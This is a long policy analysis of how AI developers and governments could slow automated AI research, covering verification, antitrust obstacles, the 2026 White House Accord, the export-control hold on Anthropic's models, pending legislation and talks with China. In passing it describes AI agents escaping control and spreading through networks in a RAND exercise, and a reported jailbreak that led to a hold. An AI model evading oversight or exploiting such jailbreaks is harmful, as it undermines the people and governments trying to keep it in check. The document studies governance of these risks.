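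Developers could check compliance with a pact through company reports, outside assessors and estimates of data-centre power, all of which already exist. Company reports are the quickest to obtain, but companies have a reason to slant them. Outside assessors can check job records and model access, and one of them, METR, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A pact between those two companies could therefore start with METR, though its current contracts would not let it tell one company what it had seen at the other.

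Power use gives outsiders an upper limit on the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

A 500-megawatt data centre can run about 333,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40% of that in practice, a 90-day run on all of them uses about 10²⁷ operations. These are round figures for illustration. Anyone who knows the building's power supply could conclude that a much larger run had not taken place there in that time. They could not tell whether the chips had been training a model or answering customers' questions, since both use electricity. They also could not detect a run spread over several sites from one building's power supply.

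Chip-level verification should eventually show what kind of work chips have done without revealing the model or customers' data. It would use devices attached to the chips or built into them, which are still in development. IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, along with hardware for testing them, prize competitions, federal research programmes and one fully verifiable data centre. These are still proposals, so developers and governments that meet a trigger this year are unlikely to have working devices within months.

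Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The team also estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. These estimates come from people who advocate an agreement, so they should be checked independently.

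American developers could do without chip-level devices if they all let the same trusted inspectors examine their records. The devices matter more for an agreement with companies or countries that would refuse those inspectors.

### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

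Felstead finds that the risk rises with the degree of commitment. If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the companies have a better defence, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that the companies had an agreement.

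Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement among developers. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

By this standard, technical warnings carry the least risk. Federal antitrust officials wrote in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates. Waiting periods and caps on training runs are therefore riskier, because both delay products.

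Developers could agree on a minimum share of spending for alignment, but an understanding that nobody would exceed it could be illegal. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects them. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, and that they should have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those.

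Even a weak legal threat can stop developers from cooperating. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their own companies' lawyers as a central reason the companies don't work together more.

#### Getting clearance

Developers have had no official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines. The two agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued no replacement by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. One proposal from the inquiry would protect research collaborations with a market share below 25%, a threshold the leading developers together would probably exceed.

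Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which they describe a plan and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. An answer usually takes several months, but officials can move quickly when they want to. In 2020 the agencies promised answers within seven days for urgent projects against COVID-19. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent lawsuits by states or private parties.

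The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives registered joint research projects some antitrust protection, including from triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* judges that the Act would only partly protect a pacing agreement. The law firm adds that companies would also have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, which PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes as narrow and meant for safety measures. A narrow waiver might not cover limits on pace. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Legal and press reports up to mid-October mention no waiver or review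 letter for such an agreement.

The response was mostly cool. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, suggested existing law left room for safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern.

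Woodward is probably right about warnings and shared tests. But he and the other officials were discussing cooperation on safety, and none of them is on record as accepting a joint limit on pace. A developer should take up his offer with a specific draft agreement before it meets a trigger, because asking for clearance afterwards could use up all the time before the next generation of models.

Felstead thinks a statute would solve the problem most cleanly, since companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. He also considers a statute the least likely solution in the near term.

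### What the companies agreed to in 2026

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

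Beyond that, their personal comments show little agreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is unsure what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

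In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. The coordination among companies would include common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He gave no figure for those limits in his summary of the plan. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

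Several rivals responded within hours. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but he did not promise to limit anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If so, automated research would continue at full speed. Zuckerberg did not endorse the call for a slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

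The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company made four commitments:

- Internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking other systems.
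- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while measuring different things.

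The Accord does not limit compute or pace. It contains no waiting period, no cap on training runs, no minimum for alignment and no condition under which anyone must stop. Its opening principle, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a joint limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

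Companies could still use the regular meetings to agree on how to report an acceleration factor or when a waiting period begins, and officials attending could warn them if a discussion raised antitrust problems.

The July statement and the September essay don't bind anyone to slow down either. By the end of November, the closest thing to a pacing rule was Anthropic's 14-day wait, which no rival had to match. Amodei, who now wants a legal limit, argued in September that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation takes too long, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

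### Plan A and the objection about China

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published the most ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban rapid intelligence explosions, and AI far beyond human ability arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, the plan has four principles:

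- Buy time by keeping AI research to a more historically normal pace.
- Publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, including training methods, while keeping customers' use private.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities.
- Make the progress reversible, so that a country that breaks the deal cannot race ahead with the chips built during it.

Under the fourth principle, each country might build new data centres abroad, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that its rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war. Without this arrangement, if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

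Kokotajlo expects that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open, permitted projects. That is plausible while those projects keep advancing with vastly more compute. It is less convincing for the mid-2030s, when under the plan everyone would pause AI at the level of top human experts. A secret project could then read all the published research and would only have to overtake rivals that had paused.

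The plan's authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The interview's host places the president's decision in 2028 or 2029, while Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. The full plan would come much too late to respond to a trigger met in 2026, but its preparatory steps, such as building verification devices and limiting research compute, could start now.

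Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Chinese developers might gain ground in the meantime, but he argues that slowing American companies slows them too, because much of their progress follows from American progress.

An American agreement to slow down would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American work. Suppose developers in both countries had been moving at the same pace, and an agreement halved the pace of US companies. If Chinese developers copied nothing, a six-month American lead would last a year. If half of their progress came from following American work, they would slow to three quarters of their old pace, and the lead would last two years. The effect would weaken as they caught up and had less to copy.

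Amodei proposes slowing down while restricting China by other means, including controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft and copying of models. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back the country's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Export controls may therefore protect the American lead during a domestic slowdown but make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

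The objection is weak against a brief slowdown, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, but much stronger against an open-ended American pause, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up. The United States would then need an agreement it could verify inside Chinese data centres.

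## What a government can order within months

A government can impose the same limit on every developer under its jurisdiction, so none of them has to trust its rivals or fear an antitrust suit. Officials can make an informal request in a day and issue an order under an existing power within days, but a new law usually takes a year or more to draft, pass and bring into force. In June 2026 the United States held back one frontier model by order and another by request.

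### The holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter suspending access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

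Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

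Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and Anthropic claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, the same standard would have stopped almost every new model. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and outsiders cannot check its account because the letter is secret.

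The Commerce Department ended the suspension on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the decision to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had the same worries about hacking. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve preview customers one at a time. The press reported the hold on 25 June, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

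Hashim mentions no legal power behind this hold, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. Hashim described the result as a de facto licensing regime and welcomed it, although the government had not defined a standard for a safe model. Two months earlier, Transformer had complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that developers were free to ignore whatever government testers found.

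One reported reason for the GPT-5.6 delay was to let the government finish its own testing framework. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process were confidential. Federal agencies faced a lawsuit in September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

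In these cases, stopping a release took between a few hours and a few days. That speed depended on preparation, since US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

### Whether any existing power reaches internal use

Neither hold targeted internal use, so OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 to build its next model while the public waited for access. The Fable order went a little further because it also covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals, so the company had to cut off part of its research staff from its best models overnight.

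An order of this kind would still be a poor way to slow automated research. American employees could keep working, and one employee can supervise many AI agents. As AI does more of the work, a developer needs fewer people with access to the model and loses less when foreign staff are locked out. The legal basis also fits poorly, because a doubled pace of research has no direct connection with weapons of mass destruction. Commerce would have to argue that the resulting models could help someone build such weapons.

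Other powers have different gaps:

| Authority | Time until it takes effect | Reach over internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Hours to days | Whatever the developer accepts |
| Export-control letter | Hours to days | Employees who are foreign nationals |
| Defense Production Act | About three months for a reporting order | Information about training; a power to stop it is untested |
| Procurement | Weeks to months | Only through conditions a developer accepts |
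| EU AI Act | Probably months | Doubtful for a model that never leaves the company |
| New state or federal law | A year or more | Whatever the law provides |

*Government powers over frontier models. The times are estimates from the cases in this section.*

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industries that matter to national defence, including the power to demand information from them. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report large training runs and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to put the requirement in place. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order could require developers to report acceleration factors and internal models. The Act also lets a president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and a lawyer might argue, on a broad reading, that this includes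 moving computing power away from a training run. A developer would challenge that in court.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main emergency law for economic matters, is less promising. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Both conditions are hard to meet when an American company uses its own model in its own data centre.

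A government can also use its purchasing to influence developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep a supplier out of defence work. Transformer reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. A threat to stop buying is hard to believe when the government's analysts want the product. Conditions in new contracts would work better, such as a requirement that officials can test each model before the developer's researchers use it.

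The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. However, a recall only removes a model from the European market, so research with it could continue in California. Because the Commission would also have to gather evidence first, acting would probably take months rather than weeks.

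An informal request is therefore the only fast way to cover all internal use. Officials would name a model, ask the developer not to use it for research on later models until a set date, and say what would end the hold. An embedded evaluator could then check the access records. This might take one to two weeks if officials already have a good notice.

But the developer could refuse. OpenAI had more reason to comply over GPT-5.6 than it would over internal use, because an export-control letter would bar only some of its staff from using a model internally. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. No such process existed for deployment or for research inside a company.

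### How senior officials decide

Officials may not use even these powers after a trigger. The research organisation RAND has studied how they might behave in an AI crisis, in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario. In each run, typically 10 to 16 participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security.

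In the first half of the scenario, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, which are spreading through the world's networks. Participants had to recommend a response in each half.

Participants' recommendations depended mostly on who they thought was responsible for the attack. Those who suspected China wanted measures incompatible with the ones for terrorists or a rogue AI, so the group most urgently needed to identify the attacker. Participants also found that the government had no detailed plan and could not analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Many pointed out that the people who could are mostly employed by AI companies.

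A research automation trigger would be harder in one respect, because it has no victims and no attacker. Instead of attributing an attack, officials would have to work out why research has sped up and whether it will speed up further. METR could not settle the second question after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Officials who think the doubling is a one-off will want to wait, while those who expect it to compound will want to hold the next model back, so they could easily spend the available weeks arguing about the forecast.

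RAND's team expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents, and the events of 2026 fit that expectation. The Commerce Department acted on a reported jailbreak within days. On 3 December, three weeks after Anthropic declared its trigger met, the White House's AI task force and six companies met and agreed on deadlines for the voluntary White House Accord, according to Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January. None of the published deadlines concerns the pace of research.

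The exercises are limited evidence, because players risk nothing in a two-hour game and the scenario was an attack. But the format is inexpensive to run, and players don't need to prepare. The White House could run a version in which officials receive a developer's notice and must decide before the session ends whether to ask for a hold on a named model.

The natural body to coordinate the government's response is the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump created in the autumn. Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton to lead it (*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). Having a single named official with access to intelligence would help with coordination. Little is publicly known about what the Force may order, and its title gives it no authority that the agencies lack.

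### How long legislation takes

State laws give the best idea of how long developers have between the signing of a law and their first duties under it. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, a little over a year after it was signed. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than either by requiring outside audits, but these don't start until 2028. At an acceleration factor of 2, AI would make about three years of progress at the old pace between the signing and the first audit.

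Long delays are reasonable because auditors have to be trained and companies need to know what the auditors will check. They suit a technology that changes slowly. A legislature could shorten them by requiring simple duties, such as keeping access records, immediately and delaying only the full audit.

No comprehensive federal AI law existed on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), but several had been proposed. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Keith describes a proposed Frontier AI Act that would override state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator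 from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The most drastic route is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Unlike the other routes, it would clearly apply to research inside the companies.

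Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. A law that slows AI research therefore needs either his signature or a good number of Republican votes. Incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

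Even a bill introduced on the first day of the new Congress would have to pass committees and both chambers, and an agency would then need staff and rules before it could block anything. The second half of 2027 is optimistic, and 2028 seems more likely. The annual defence bill is a faster way to legislate, but the AI provisions under discussion for it concern chip exports to China.

### Amodei's five rules

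Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the most detailed proposal from a developer for closing the gap over internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece with a useful summary, lists the five rules:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer must assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents.
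- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable, after a defined administrative process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them, as banks admit their supervisors.
- **A speed limit.** The waiting period of 60 to 90 days becomes law for every frontier developer.
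- **Pacing.** A qualified agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. It can block a model that passes a threshold without the safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent.

Amodei prefers this kind of blocking to a cap on computing power. According to Infocom, the rules would set a national minimum, so states could be stricter, and companies would stay liable for harm they cause even if they complied.

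The fifth rule matters most for a trigger. An agency could make a doubling of research speed one of its thresholds and require evidence that people can still check the AI's work. Amodei's summary refers to a model's capability, though, so Congress would have to write the pace of research into the law.

Anthropic has lobbied for a different approach. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill that the company had already given members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. A doubled pace of research would not come close to meeting the bill's risk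 threshold, and the bill would have ruled out a letter like the one in June.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI called the November essay very good but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He suggests testing this by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

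Others think the rules are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in them would stop progress from speeding up dramatically from today's pace. He is right about the waiting period, since developers lose little by waiting while each new model adds only a modest gain, but less clearly right about the fifth rule, because an agency with strict thresholds could stop much of that progress.

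Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more serious objection. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so judging models one by one will fail, and companies will carry on with official approval. How much damage this uncertainty does depends on who bears the burden of proof. A model whose danger can't be determined would be allowed if the agency had to show that it was dangerous, but held back if the developer had to show that it was safe. Amodei's fifth rule could lean towards putting the burden on the developer, provided that inspectors can confirm the required safeguards.

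From the opposite side, Hot Air argues that the rules would protect Anthropic because the only qualified auditors come from the same small community. The pool is small, but the proposal lets governments supply their own evaluators, which would meet the objection if governments could hire them. Hot Air also relays a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. That low threshold matters less because, according to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill also limits coverage to developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending, which would exclude nearly all start-ups.

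According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would control the officials with the power to switch models off. This is a reasonable worry after June. A statute should at least require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic got.

### Building the capacity to act

An agency needs people who understand thresholds before it can set them. The Institute for Progress report that proposed "if-then" pacing, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), makes 23 recommendations meant to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and developers directly. It also recommends that the White House settle which agency does what, that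 intelligence agencies follow AI development abroad more closely, and that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

If five developers each finished a model every five weeks, as Anthropic did last summer, CAISI would face about 52 models a year. Its whole budget would then provide about $1.6 million per model, four times the computing bill for METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI. That seems enough to test the models, but not to study each company's research as well.

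Hiring may be harder than funding. Celia Ford notes in Transformer that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in the field. In the spring, the Commerce Department also reportedly dropped a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as CAISI's next director after he had begun the hiring formalities.

The main objection to these recommendations is that they would not stop anything. Fist and colleagues finished their report in August, when independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up and preparation was a sensible priority. Since METR's November finding, preparation has looked late. A bigger budget that Congress approves in 2027 will not help anyone judge a model that arrives this winter. The White House could assign responsibilities within a few weeks without Congress, so it should do that first.

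People who distrust regulators have the opposite worry, that guidelines and thresholds will turn into a licensing system. Fist and colleagues partly share this worry. One of their criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump dismissed the September call for pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins." He argues that strict rules would slow American companies while China caught up, and that the country that leads in AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage. Chinese developers are close on some measures. Moonshot AI, which an American law would not bind, published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to Freedom Bunker, the model was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

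Trump's adviser David Sacks has the best practical argument against testing before release. In August he compared it to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He pointed out that federal regulators can take years to approve new aircraft and drugs, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). While a model awaits approval, it is not being used to find software flaws or help with medical research. An expensive approval process also favours large companies that can afford it.

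The administration's conduct in June supports him. Its officials cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users, gave no detailed reasons and reversed the decision 18 days later. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued over the harm to its business. The National Security Agency also reportedly lost access to Mythos. Anyone who wants to give officials power over internal research has to explain why they would use it better than they used their power in June.

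Adequate staffing would partly address the concern about a queue. With 52 models a year and 30 days for each review, CAISI would have four or five reviews under way at any time, which an agency with the right people could manage. The comparison with China also needs care, because an index of released models leaves out those that American developers keep internal, and a small gap on one index doesn't imply a small gap on other measures. In April, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier.

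Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. This is the weakest part of his case, because it leaves companies facing decisions they can't predict or appeal. The administration has already shown it will stop a model it considers dangerous. Its dispute with Amodei is partly about when to intervene and whether to write the rules down.

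Competition with China is a weak argument against keeping one model out of one company's research for a few weeks, as it is against Anthropic's six-week delay.

### The channel to China

A government that fears losing to China can also talk to it. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his essay. The two countries also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

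A hotline message takes minutes, but faster research is not an incident, and neither government has a duty to report it. Fist and colleagues recommend using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Officials would probably need many months to write the guidelines, and longer to prepare any verification that involves inspections.

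China has sent mixed signals about recursive self-improvement. Its official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards it, so Chinese negotiators would already be familiar with the subject. But in September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and leading Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan for achieving it. When Amodei called for a slowdown two days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

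American officials would also have to decide how much to tell Beijing. If they said that an American company had doubled its pace, Chinese leaders might take the risk more seriously, or they might order their own developers to go faster. It is safer to first tell Beijing what the United States is doing in response, such as not using a new model for research until testers have examined it, and to offer to explain the tests.
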